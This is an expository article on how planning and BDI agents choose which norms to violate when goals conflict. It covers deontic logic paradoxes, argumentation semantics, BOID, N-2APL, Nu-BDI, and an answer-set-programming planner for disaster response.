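# How planning agents can decide which obligations to violate

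## Plans, norms and violations: the concepts needed

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Researchers have been trying to combine the two since the early 2000s, because an agent that plans its way through a hospital or along a public road also has rules to follow, and sometimes no plan reaches the goal without breaking a rule.

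At half past twelve, a hospital robot has the goal of delivering a dose of medicine from the pharmacy to a ward before one o'clock. It can take one of two routes. The first runs along a corridor past sleeping patients, and a hospital rule forbids robots there during the rest hour, from noon to one. The second goes through the kitchen, where another rule forbids anyone to carry drugs. The robot can stay where it is and keep both rules, or deliver the dose and break one. If the hospital also obliges the robot to deliver doses on time, staying put breaks a rule too. The robot then needs a way to choose which rule to break, and preferably a way to explain its choice when a nurse asks.

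### Classical planning

A planner works from a model of what actions do. The standard model goes back to Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, whose program searched for a sequence of operators that would turn an initial description of the world into one from which a goal formula followed. Geffner (2026), in *Representation learning to act and plan*, gives the modern version of the language. A state is a set of atoms, simple facts such as at(robot, pharmacy), and an atom is true in a state if it belongs to the set. Each action comes with three further sets of atoms: the preconditions, which must be true before the agent can act, the atoms the action adds, and the atoms it deletes. Applying action a in state s therefore gives

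γ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), provided that Pre(a) ⊆ s.

Moving from the pharmacy to the corridor, for instance, has the precondition at(robot, pharmacy), deletes that atom and adds at(robot, corridor).

Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, defines a classical planning problem as a triple (Σ, s₀, S_g), where Σ contains the states, the actions and the transition function γ, s₀ is the initial state, and S_g is the set of goal states. The function γ is undefined where an action's preconditions fail. Nau calls any sequence of actions a plan, and calls a plan a solution if the agent can apply each action in turn and the last state belongs to S_g. Agents under norms often have several goals that they cannot all achieve, so from here on a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying at least one goal.

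Leaving detours aside, the robot has two plans:

- π₁ = ⟨take the dose, move to the corridor, move to the ward, hand over the dose⟩
- π₂ = ⟨take the dose, move to the kitchen, move to the ward, hand over the dose⟩

If every action costs 1, both plans cost 4, and a classical planner may return either.

The model is simple because it makes strong assumptions, which Nau lists as a finite and static world, a single actor who does one thing at a time, no explicit time, actions with certain effects, and full knowledge of the current state. Most real environments break these assumptions, as Nau grants, and the resulting errors are tolerable when they are rare and mild. Some of the assumptions cause more trouble for norms. Without a clock, the model cannot express "before one o'clock", so the rest hour has to become an atom, rest-hour, that stays true for the whole problem. With a single actor, the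 model also cannot represent other agents whose duties might depend on what the robot does.

### Norms that an agent can break

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) lists the usual parts of a norm: a modality (obligation or prohibition), a context condition that picks out the situations in which the norm applies, and a normative condition that must or must not occur in those situations. The corridor rule is a prohibition with the context rest-hour and the normative condition at(robot, corridor). The kitchen rule is a prohibition with the context carrying(dose) and the normative condition at(robot, kitchen).

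A violation occurs when a norm is in force and the agent does not do what it requires. A prohibition is easy to check by running the plan forward from s₀ and looking at each state. For example, π₁ passes through a state that contains both rest-hour and at(robot, corridor), so it violates the corridor rule. Obligations are harder to check, since an agent that has not yet done its duty may still do it at the next step. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, discuss someone who is obliged to visit a relative and always puts it off. They conclude that every obligation to do something should have a deadline.

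A designer can make the checking unnecessary by building the norm into the rules for which actions are possible. If the move into the corridor has the extra precondition that rest-hour be false, γ has no value for that move at half past twelve, and the search never builds π₁. A norm that removes forbidden plans from the search in this way is a hard norm. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) calls an agent in this position "regimented" and contrasts it with an agent under enforcement, which can comply or not and is rewarded or punished accordingly. Enforcement corresponds to soft norms, which leave the forbidden plans available at a cost. The formal change from hard to soft norms can be small. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) begins with norms as hard constraints and makes them soft by redefining a single function to assign every agent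 a cost for each joint action in each state, so that destructive actions become possible again, but at a high cost.

Hard norms guarantee compliance, which is what a designer wants for a rule that nobody should ever break. They also do little harm as long as some compliant plan exists. In the robot's case, no plan complies with both rules, so if both are hard, the planner reports that the goal is unreachable, just as it would if both doors were physically blocked. That report doesn't show which rule stood in the way or how serious it would have been to break it. A hard norm also leaves the agent unable to reason about a violation after it has happened. If a technician pushes the robot into the corridor at half past twelve, the robot is in a situation that is unreachable in its model.

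So the two kinds of "cannot" belong in separate parts of the model, with γ for what actions do and a set of norms for what the agent ought to do. Logicians make the same distinction. Whatever is necessary is true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) points out that the matching principle for obligation, "if it is obligatory that p, then p", is clearly false, because people violate obligations.

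### Getting from norms to obligations

A conditional norm does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything now. Detachment is the step from the conditional norm to an actual obligation. Write O(q | p) for "if p, then q is obligatory" and Oq for "q is obligatory". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* distinguishes two patterns:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q | p), infer Oq.
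- Deontic detachment: from Op and O(q | p), infer Oq.

Suppose the hospital also requires any robot that enters the corridor during the rest hour to report this to the nurse on duty. Once the robot has entered, factual detachment gives it an actual obligation to report.

Pigozzi and van der Torre illustrate deontic detachment with an example from the logician David Makinson about instructions to authors. If the text area is 25 by 15 cm, the main text must be in 12-point type, and if the main text is in 12-point type, the references must be in 10-point. With a text area of that size, the references ought to be in 10-point, whether or not the main text is in 12-point yet. The same reasoning fails in another of Makinson's examples. John owes Peter $1,000, so John ought to pay; if John pays, Peter ought to write a receipt. But Peter has no duty to write one until John has paid. Makinson attributes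 the difference to the passage of time and to the two duties falling on different people. A planning agent faces at least the first problem, since its actions come one after another. If it applies deontic detachment freely, its plan will include duties whose conditions the plan never makes true.

Factual detachment is difficult to apply because it is unclear what counts as a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a man who is going to kill his mother but could refrain. If the fact that he will kill her is enough, then a norm such as "if you kill her, kill her gently" obliges him to kill her gently. Many logicians therefore restrict factual detachment to conditions that are settled, for instance because it is too late to change them. A planner can treat the steps of a candidate plan as settled relative to that plan, even though nothing about the future is settled while the agent is still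 deciding. It can suppose that the robot follows π₁, detach the duty to report when the robot enters the corridor, and check whether any later step fulfils it. Obligations that a plan triggers can also change which plan is best.

### When obligations conflict

The best-known deontic logic is standard deontic logic, or SDL, which grew out of a 1951 proposal by Georg Henrik von Wright. It adds to ordinary propositional logic the rule that every theorem is obligatory and two axioms:

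- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p

The semantics uses possible worlds. Op is true if p holds in every world that is ideal by the standards in force. There is always at least one such world.

In SDL, we can write d for delivering the dose on time, c for using the corridor and k for using the kitchen. The hospital's rules are then Od, O¬c and O¬k. There is no third route, so d → (c ∨ k) holds in every world under consideration, including the ideal ones, and therefore O(d → (c ∨ k)). By axiom K, this and Od give O(c ∨ k). But O¬c and O¬k together give O¬(c ∨ k), and axiom D doesn't allow both obligations to hold. The hospital's rules are therefore inconsistent, and since anything follows from an inconsistency in classical logic, it follows that the robot is obliged to perform every action.

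The philosopher W. D. Ross had already offered a way to describe such cases without contradiction. *What Makes Right Actions Right* separates a "prima facie duty" from a duty proper. An act is a prima facie duty because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be a duty proper if it were not also of some other kind that matters morally. The encyclopedia entry *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)* lists promise keeping, gratitude and reparation among these duties. In current usage, a prima facie obligation holds unless something outweighs it, and an all-things-considered obligation remains after the agent has resolved the conflicts. The robot has three prima facie obligations, and at most two of them can also be all-things-considered obligations.

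Ross's method for finding out which duties survive is to study the situation until we form the "considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more binding than the others. A conscientious person can follow this method, but a programmer has to replace the considered opinion with something a machine can compute. Designs for norm-aware planners differ mostly in what they replace it with.

### Obligations that follow a violation

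The duty to report the corridor trip is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that comes into force because the agent has violated another. The duty to apologise for a broken promise is the everyday case. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that obligations of this sort are surprisingly hard to formalise, using four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go to the assistance of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
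3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

Nothing here seems contradictory, and no sentence seems to follow from the rest. Yet in SDL and many similar systems, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, the formal versions come out inconsistent or break some other plausible condition, such as independence. Write g for going and t for telling, so that sentence 1 is Og and sentence 4 is ¬g. That leaves a choice about the two conditionals:

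| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Inconsistent: 1 and 2 give Ot, while 3 and 4 give O¬t |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 is redundant, since it follows from Og |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 is redundant, since it follows from ¬g |

The clash in the first row is a clash between the two kinds of detachment, deontic for Ot and factual for O¬t.

Making both conditionals necessary truths, □(g → Ot) and □(¬g → O¬t), avoids the problems in the table, since the set is then consistent and its members are independent. Pigozzi and van der Torre object that this gets the ideal wrong. If Jones does not go (¬g), O¬t follows while Og still holds, so in every ideal world he goes to his neighbours without telling them he is coming. They also point out that SDL only divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal. This seems the more basic problem, at least for an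 agent that has to choose among violations, because SDL cannot rank the available options when all of them are non-ideal.

Later logics do rank them. In dyadic deontic logic, which takes the conditional O(q | p) as basic, Chisholm's sentences correspond to an ordering of situations from best to worst:

g ∧ t > g ∧ ¬t > ¬g ∧ ¬t > ¬g ∧ t

O(q | p) is true when q holds in the best p-worlds, and on this ordering sentences 1 to 3 are all true. But the logic does not allow factual detachment, so we cannot use sentence 4 to derive that Jones, who is staying at home, actually ought not to tell.

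Another family of logics represents the norms explicitly and sets some of them aside when they do not fit the facts. If Jones does not go, the norm to go is set aside, and the remaining norms correctly imply that he ought not to tell. But the conclusions then contain no record that Jones has broken the norm to go, which Pigozzi and van der Torre call the drowning problem. Exceptions are also usually treated by setting norms aside, so they are easy to confuse with violations. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot devised cottage regulations under which there must be no fence, any fence must be white, and there must be a fence if the cottage stands near a cliff. A white fence by the cliff violates nothing, while a white fence on flat ground still violates the norm against fences, although painting it white makes the violation less bad. An agent that counts its violations has to distinguish these two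 cases, and to plan with contrary-to-duty obligations it must also rank the bad outcomes.

### Arguments that attack each other

Formal argumentation is another way to handle conflict, and it produces reasons in the process. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defines an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a relation between them. The arguments have no inner structure, and only the attacks between them matter.

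Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, explains how to evaluate a framework by giving each argument one of three labels. An argument is in if all its attackers are out. It is out if at least one attacker is in. Otherwise it is undecided. Caminada's first example has three arguments:

- A: Ralph goes fishing, because it is Sunday.
- B: Ralph does not go fishing, because it is Mother's Day and he visits his parents.
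- C: Ralph cannot visit his parents, because it is a leap year and they are on vacation.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so C is in, which makes B out. B is A's only attacker, so A is in and Ralph goes fishing.

Three arguments can also all be undecided. Bert says that Ernie is unreliable, Ernie says the same of Elmo, and Elmo says the same of Bert. Suppose Bert's argument is in. Then its attacker, Elmo's argument, must be out, which requires Ernie's to be in, which requires Bert's to be out, a contradiction. Supposing that Bert's is out leads to a contradiction in the same way, so all three are undecided.

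Dung's own definitions use sets of arguments. A set is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. The preferred extensions are the admissible sets that no larger admissible set contains. Each is a position that someone could defend. To build the more cautious grounded extension, we start from the empty set and add every argument that the current set defends, repeating until nothing changes. In Ralph's case, the first round adds C, the second adds A, and the process stops at {A, C}.

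For the robot, one argument supports the corridor and another supports the kitchen, and each attacks the other. The grounded extension is empty because both arguments are attacked. There are two preferred extensions, one for each route. Either violation is therefore defensible, and the designer has to add preferences to settle the choice. An attack then counts as a defeat only if the attacked argument is not strictly preferred to its attacker.

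Which norm an agent violates can depend on how it compares arguments, as an example in *Handling Norms in Multi-Agent System by Means of Formal Argumentation* (da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues, 2017) shows. You are going to a party. An acquaintance wants you to drink if you go (priority 1), your best friend wants you to drive if you go (priority 2), and your mother insists that you not drive if you drink (priority 3, the highest). You cannot satisfy all three. One argument is that you should drink because you are going, and so should not drive. Another is that you should drive because you are going. If you compare the arguments by their last norm, your mother's outranks your friend's, so you drink and don't drive. If you compare them by their weakest norm, the argument against driving has only priority 1, because it relies on the acquaintance's request. Your friend's request has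 priority 2, so you drink and drive.

A third option is to stay sober and drive, which violates only the acquaintance's norm, the least important of the three. Neither method returns this option, because both start from the fact that you are at the party, detach the obligation to drink, and find no argument against that obligation. A planner would have found the option immediately, since it only requires leaving out the action of drinking.

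### What each side lacks

An ordering of situations is a poor guide to action even when the ordering is right. Pigozzi and van der Torre remark that people may prefer sunshine to rain, but nobody concludes that the sun ought to shine. In their fence example, the situations are ranked from best to worst as no fence, a white fence and a black fence, but the owner needs a ranking of actions: remove the fence, or failing that paint it white, or failing that paint it black. Preferences also leave out causes. A student might rank a good grade without homework above a good grade with it, but that ranking doesn't include the fact that doing homework produces good grades.

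A deontic logic may therefore let us derive that the robot ought to report its trip through the corridor, but not which actions would get the report made, or whether the route to the nurse's desk leads back through the corridor and so to a second violation. A classical planner routinely finds such sequences of actions. But its model contains states, actions and costs and no norms, so π₁ and π₂ are just two plans of cost 4, and a plan that also reports to the nurse is just a longer one. To combine deontic logic with planning, a designer has to check the norms against every state a plan passes through, including norms that take effect only because the plan violates another norm, and then supply some basis for preferring one set of violations to another.

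## Choosing among ready-made plans: BOID and N-2APL

An agent that doesn't search for plans may still have to choose which obligations to violate. In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, the agent picks its plans from a library that a programmer wrote in advance. Its beliefs are its picture of the world, its desires are states it might try to bring about, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to.

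*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, gives an example of a library entry for a flood. The trigger is the news that flooding in some area X has reached a medium level. The context condition is that X is a high-risk area and that two other areas, Y and Z, are not. The steps in the body are to isolate X, evacuate its people to Y, and send emergency services from Z to X. The entry is a recipe that becomes a plan, in the sense used so far, once the agent fills in X, Y and Z.

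When an event arrives, the agent looks up the plans with a matching trigger, discards those whose context condition is false, chooses one of the rest and adds its steps to its intentions. It then carries out one step and checks for new events. This takes little computation because the programmer has already worked out which actions lead to which goals. But a standard BDI agent cannot process norms, so the programmer also has to build them into the plan library by hand.

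### BOID: conflicts settled by a fixed order

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) added obligations as a fourth component beside beliefs, intentions and desires. Each component is a set of rules of the form a ↪ w. For example, an obligation rule makes w obligatory if a holds.

The agent starts from its observations and adds conclusions one at a time, building a set of formulas called an extension. It may apply a rule a ↪ w if the extension contains a but not ¬w. If several rules qualify, it applies the one that comes first in a fixed order, then uses its belief rules to work out the consequences before it tries anything else. It stops when no rule adds anything new. The four components can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues keep the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires override its beliefs would settle on a long holiday while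 believing that it can't get time off work.

One of their conflicts involves a conference trip. The agent intends to go, it wants a luxury hotel, and it has an obligation not to stay in one if it goes:

- Intention: ⊤ ↪ conference
- Obligation: conference ↪ ¬luxury
- Desire: ⊤ ↪ luxury

The symbol ⊤ means that the rule has no condition. The two agents below differ only in whether obligations or desires come first.

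| Step | Beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires | Beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add conference | Add conference |
| 2 | Add ¬luxury | Add luxury |
| 3 | ¬luxury blocks the desire | luxury blocks the obligation |

Broersen and colleagues call the first agent social and the second selfish. Even the social agent can violate an obligation, because its intentions take priority over its obligations. If it already intends to go to the cinema and then acquires a duty to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless it reconsiders.

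The order of the components doesn't help the hospital robot, because its conflict is among obligations. The designer has to rank the individual rules, which the simplest version of BOID requires anyway. Suppose the designer ranks delivering the dose first, staying out of the kitchen second, and staying out of the corridor third. The first two obligations enter the extension. By a belief rule, delivering the dose without going through the kitchen means using the corridor. This rule adds using the corridor to the extension, which blocks the third obligation. The robot violates the corridor rule, as the designer wanted, but the extension contains no record of a violation, which is the drowning problem again. The designer also had to supply the belief rule about the two routes. BOID passes its extension to a planning component only at the end, so without that rule all three obligations would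 enter the extension, and the planning component would have no plan that meets them all.

A more general version of BOID allows ties in the ranking and computes several extensions. Broersen and colleagues motivate it with a borrowed example. Al has to do a task for Bob and an incompatible one for Chris, and if he decides against Bob's task, he ought to tell Bob. The task may be trivial while the damage from not telling Bob is great, so Al should work out everything that follows from each choice before he makes it. A further component then selects one extension. Broersen and colleagues list possible criteria, including random choice and taking the largest extension, but acknowledge that all have drawbacks and leave the choice of criterion to further research, so BOID gives no reason to prefer one of two equally ranked obligations over the other.

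A fixed order of components is also coarse. Sadri, Stathis and Toni, in *Normative KGP Agents*, let the programmer write priorities as conditional rules, so that the order can change with the situation. In one example, John has £600, wants a £500 computer and receives a £150 parking fine. A responsible John pays the fine and perhaps makes do with a new hard disk, while an irresponsible John buys the computer. In another, John tells the local authority about an extension to his house, as one norm requires, but plants a tree that blocks his neighbour's view, which another norm forbids. An agent that puts all its obligations before all its desires, or the reverse, can't choose to follow one norm and violate the other in this way.

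Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) object in *BOID* that the agent's rules are ordered without reasons. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch sees a drowning child on the way. A BOID agent will help the child if the designer has ranked the rule to help above the rule to keep promises, but the model does not contain the reason for the ranking, which is that a life matters more than a lunch appointment. Their revised architecture adds rules that run from a purpose to an action, such as "in order to save a life, you ought to help".

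BOID never came into wide use. Meneguzzi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a robust implementation, the amount of computation it needs, and the difficulty of foreseeing how a large set of rules will interact. The BOID paper's most complicated example illustrates the last problem. An agent going to a conference already has an expensive ticket, wants a good hotel and has an obligation not to spend too much. According to the paper, the selfish agent ends up with the good hotel and without the obligation. But by the paper's definition the obligation rule still applies, since no rule derives "too much money" from an expensive ticket and a good hotel, so the agent ends up committed to both the good hotel and the budget.

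### N-2APL: deadlines and sanctions

BOID has no clock, although many real conflicts between duties are conflicts over time. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, built deadlines into the choice. Their language, N-2APL, modifies an existing BDI programming language called 2APL. It assumes an organisation that issues norms, watches for violations and imposes sanctions. A conditional obligation has the form

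⟨c, O(ι, o), d, s⟩

and means that if c holds, agent ι must bring about o before the deadline d, or else incur the sanction s. For example, a reviewer to whom a conference has assigned a paper must return the review before the notification phase starts, or go on a blacklist. A prohibition names a forbidden state p in place of o, and the agent incurs the sanction every time it brings p about.

The organisation performs factual detachment by sending the agent the resulting obligation or prohibition when c becomes true. The agent adds an obligation to its goals, with its deadline and a priority that reflects how important it is to avoid the sanction. It then looks for a recipe to achieve the obligation, as for any other goal. The agent checks its plans against a prohibition, which a plan violates if p is among the effects of its actions. The agent complies only to avoid sanctions, so a norm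 without a sanction would give it no reason to comply.

The agent also needs to know how long each plan takes. Some plans, which Alechina and colleagues call atomic, can only run one at a time, while others can run alongside anything. A reviewer can eat a sandwich on the train while reviewing a paper, but can't review two papers at once. To decide what to do, the agent goes through its candidate plans from the highest priority to the lowest:

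1. If the plan violates a prohibition of higher priority than the plan itself, drop it.
2. If the plan can run in parallel, start it now, provided that it will finish by its deadline.
3. If the plan is atomic, insert it among the atomic plans accepted so far, in order of deadline. Keep it if all of them still finish on time, and otherwise drop it.

The paper describes a reviewer with a family emergency but gives no figures. Suppose that there are four atomic plans, with times in hours from now:

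| Plan | Priority | Duration | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the emergency | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Review for a major conference | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Review for workshop A | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Review for workshop B | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The emergency takes hours 0 to 3, and the conference review takes hours 3 to 7. The review for workshop A is due before the conference review, so it would have to be done from 3 to 5. The conference review would then finish at hour 9, an hour too late. The agent therefore drops the review for workshop A and accepts the sanction. The review for workshop B still fits, from 7 to 8, although it is the least important of the four tasks.

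The same example can include a prohibition. The agent can reach the emergency in time only by parking illegally, and avoiding the fine has priority 2. The emergency has priority 4, so the agent parks illegally and accepts the fine as well. If avoiding the fine had priority 5, the agent would drop the emergency and would have time for all three reviews.

As in BOID, the priorities determine the type of agent. A social agent that ranks every obligation above its own goals fulfills all the obligations for which it has feasible plans. A selfish agent may, in the worst case, incur every sanction.

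### What the schedule guarantees, and at what price

Alechina and colleagues first prove that no agent can always find the best possible set of plans by a tractable procedure, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially. If all the plans have the same deadline and their priorities are numbers to add up, the task is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. They therefore settle for a weaker standard. A set of plans is preference-maximal if the agent can carry out all of it on time, and if every plan left out has one of these defects:

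- it cannot meet its deadline even on its own;
- it clashes with plans in the set that all have the same or a higher priority;
- it violates a prohibition of the same or a higher priority.

They prove that the algorithm always returns such a set, in time that grows with the square of the number of plans. The standard is weaker, though. For example, if three plans have equal priority and the first clashes with each of the other two, the agent may choose only the first, even though it could have carried out the other two.

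The remaining theorems show how much the result depends on the restrictions in the language. If prohibitions have deadlines, scheduling becomes intractable, and the agent must either solve that problem or give up its guarantee of a preference-maximal set. It faces the same choice if plans may contain atomic parts, if atomic plans can't run alongside the others, or if it can't carry out several external actions at the same time.

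The priorities are ordinal, so one goal or sanction of higher priority outweighs any number of lower ones. In the example, the reviewer could have skipped the conference review and finished both workshop reviews by hour 6. The algorithm never compares these options, however bad it would be to let down both workshops. Similarly, a plan of priority 4 goes ahead whether it violates one prohibition of priority 3 or twenty. Alechina and colleagues accept this because they doubt that sanctions can be added together: someone may know that a late review for a major conference is worse than one for a workshop without knowing whether it is worse than two late workshop reviews.

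The norms are simple too. The organisation derives obligations from the current state, so the agent can't anticipate an obligation that its own plan will trigger. A violation has no consequence except the sanction. Once a deadline has passed, the agent abandons the plan, because the sanction is now certain and a late review is worth no more than no review. The language has no contrary-to-duty obligations, so it can't express a duty to warn the organisers that the review will be late.

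### Adjusting a plan before giving up on the norm

A prohibition often rules out only some ways of carrying out a recipe. Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012), in *Nu-BDI*, use this to customise plans. Their agent goes through its library and attaches constraints to every step that an active norm affects. If a norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and areas 3 and 6 are unsafe, the evacuation step receives the constraints Y ≠ 3 and Y ≠ 6, and the recipe stays available for all other areas. An obligation to reroute traffic from area 2 through a nearby area adds 3 ≤ Z ≤ 5 to the rerouting step. (As printed, the algorithm mishandles forbidden ranges. It negates each bound separately and requires both results, so a ban on areas 3 to 5 becomes the impossible demand that Y be below 3 and above 5.)

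Sometimes no choice of areas satisfies the constraints, and an agent that insists on compliance then has no plan. Meneguzzi and colleagues consider this inadequate where a task is impossible without a violation, so they rank plans by utility instead. The later paper, *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, gives the formula

utility(p) = base(p) + f · w_f − v · w_v

where base(p) is the value of the goals that plan p achieves, f and v are the numbers of norms it fulfils and violates, and w_f and w_v are fixed weights. To count violations, the agent simulates the plan step by step and updates the norms after each action. This lets it foresee norms that the plan itself brings into force, which an N-2APL agent can't do.

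In the flood example, area 1 is in danger, and isolating it makes area 2 unsafe, which activates the ban on evacuating people there. There is also an obligation to send emergency services from area 2, 3 or 4. With a base value of 0 and both weights set to 1, the agent's six options come out as follows:

| Evacuate to | Send services from | Ban on unsafe areas | Obligation to send from nearby | Utility |
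|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends services from area 4. If areas 3 and 4 have no room for evacuees, only the first three options remain, and all of them violate the ban. The agent then takes one of the first two, which at least fulfil the obligation. Unless the designer caps the number of violations, the agent would act even if every utility were negative, because it compares the options only with one another and never with doing nothing.

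The table also shows the drawback of using a single weight for all violations. Moving residents into an unsafe area scores the same as sending rescuers from one area too far away. N-2APL can rank these two violations but, unlike this formula, doesn't take into account how many violations there are.

### The limits of the library

In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues compare N-2APL, the architecture of Meneguzzi and colleagues, and five other approaches, and find that none of them can add steps to a plan to comply with a norm. Their example is a commuter whose plan for taking the train is to go to the station, board, wait and get off. Passengers must have a ticket or pay a fine. An agent with this plan can ride without a ticket or choose another means of transport, but it can't add a step to buy a ticket.

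In their own design, the programmer turns the norm into a goal with separate recipes for complying and for violating, and links that goal to the right point in the commuting recipe. A ticket costs 1 and the anticipated fine is 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that is low if it values spending on public services. With a factor of 0.5 it buys the ticket, but with a factor of 2 the weighted price exceeds the fine, so it knowingly rides without one.

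The extra step still comes from a recipe that somebody wrote beforehand. If the hospital opened a lift between the pharmacy and the ward, but no recipe in the robot's library included it, the robot would keep choosing between the corridor and the kitchen and violate a norm every time. To discover the lift route itself, the robot would need a planner that generates plans from a description of the available actions.

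## Generating plans and pricing violations: the disaster-response planner

Zohreh Shams, Marina De Vos, Julian Padget and Wamberto Vasconcelos designed a planner of this kind in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*. It builds plans from individual actions and keeps those that violate norms as well as those that comply. The agent scores each plan by adding the values of the goals it achieves and subtracting the penalties for the norms it violates, then carries out a plan with the highest score.

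Winikoff and colleagues' commuter needed a predefined plan for buying a ticket, but a planner that can use any action at any point can add that step itself.

### Actions, goals and norms

The planning problem is a tuple P = (FL, Δ, A, G, N). FL is the set of fluents, which are facts that can change over time, and Δ is the set of fluents that are true at the start. A, G and N are the agent's actions, its goals and the norms that apply to it.

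Each action is a triple ⟨pr, ps, d⟩ of preconditions, effects and a duration. Building a shelter, for example, takes 4 time units and requires that the area be secure and empty of people. An action's preconditions must hold for its whole duration, and its effects take place at the end. The agent can't start two actions at the same instant, but actions can overlap unless a precondition or effect of one contradicts a precondition or effect of the other.

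A goal is a pair ⟨r, v⟩, where r lists the facts that must hold and v is the value of achieving them. A plan achieves the goal if all the facts in r hold together at some moment during the plan, even if they no longer do one time unit later. A plan must achieve at least one goal, but not necessarily all of them.

A norm has five parts, written ⟨d_o, a_con, a_sub, dl, c⟩. The disaster scenario has two norms:

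| Part | Shelter prohibition (n₁) | Water obligation (n₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Type (d_o) | Prohibition | Obligation |
| Trigger action (a_con) | Detect a shock | Detect poison |
| Target action (a_sub) | Build a shelter | Stop the water supply |
| Deadline (dl) | 3 | 2 |
| Cost of a violation (c) | 5 | 10 |

### When a plan violates a norm

If the agent starts the trigger action at time t and the action lasts d units, the norm is in force from t + d up to, but not including, t + d + dl. Starting the target action within this window complies with an obligation but violates a prohibition. Each time a plan repeats the trigger action, it creates a new instance of the norm with its own window and cost.

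The 2017 paper also defines a second reading, in which the agent has to start and finish the target action within the window. This reading suits a duty to have the main road blocked within 5 units of an earthquake, since the road isn't blocked until the action ends. But it would make the shelter prohibition impossible to violate, because a shelter takes 4 units to build and the window lasts only 3. The program uses the first reading.

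The utility of a plan π is

Utility(π) = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n),

where the first sum runs over the goals that π achieves and the second over the norm instances that it violates. Compliance earns nothing in itself. In the formula of Meneguzzi and colleagues, all violations had the same weight, whereas here a serious violation can cost more than a trivial one. Unlike the priorities in N-2APL, the costs also add up, so twenty small violations can outweigh a large one.

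### The earthquake

The agent advises an emergency team after an earthquake. At the start there are medics, wounded people and a water supply, and people still live in the area. Running a hospital requires medics, water and medicine at the same time and is worth 25. Organising a survivors' camp requires a secure area and a shelter and is worth 18.

The camp takes four actions, each of which depends on the one before: detect a shock (1 unit), evacuate the area (5), secure it (3) and build the shelter (4). Fetching medicine takes 3 units and can run alongside them. The program limits plans to 13 units, which is exactly what the camp needs, so building has to start at time 9. (The formal description of the scenario contains a slip. It allows building only if the agent has detected no shock, but evacuation requires a detected shock and no action ever removes that fact, so the camp is unreachable.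 The program leaves this condition out.)

The paper compares three plans:

| Plan | Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | None | 25 |
| 2 | Hospital and camp | Shelter prohibition, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| 3 | Hospital and camp | None | 25 + 18 = 43 |

Plan 3 is the best. The agent detects a shock at time 0, and the resulting ban on building lasts from 1 to 4, so it has expired when building starts at time 9. The plan has two violations only if the agent also detects shocks at times 7 and 8. Those shocks create bans from 8 to 11 and from 9 to 12, which both cover time 9, so the formula applies the penalty twice even though the agent builds only one shelter.

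Suppose an emergency procedure requires the checks at 7 and 8, which rules out plan 3. The agent then prefers plan 2 to plan 1 and knowingly violates the prohibition twice. If each violation subtracts c from a plan's value, building the camp adds 18 − 2c, so the agent builds it only if c is less than 9.

If the agent makes only one of the two late checks, the plan is worth 38 and building is worthwhile as long as c is less than 18. Setting c to 10 would therefore stop an agent that had made both checks from building, but not one that had made only one, although the shelter is no safer in the second case. If the time limit were three units longer, the agent could make both checks, fetch the medicine while it waits, and start building at time 12 without violating anything.

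The water obligation plays no part in the best plan, because neither goal requires the agent to test the water.

### Finding the plans with answer set programming

Shams and her co-authors implemented the model in answer set programming (ASP). An ASP programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver returns the sets of facts that satisfy them, called answer sets. In this program, each answer set describes one plan. A rule has the form "head :- body" and means that the head is true if the body is. The program relies mainly on two special kinds of rule.

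A choice rule generates the candidates:

`{executed(A,S)} :- action(A,D), state(S).`

In every state S, the agent may start any action A or leave it out. Constraints, which are rules without a head, then discard the candidates that match their body:

`:- inprog(A,S), action(A,D), not pre(A,S), state(S).`

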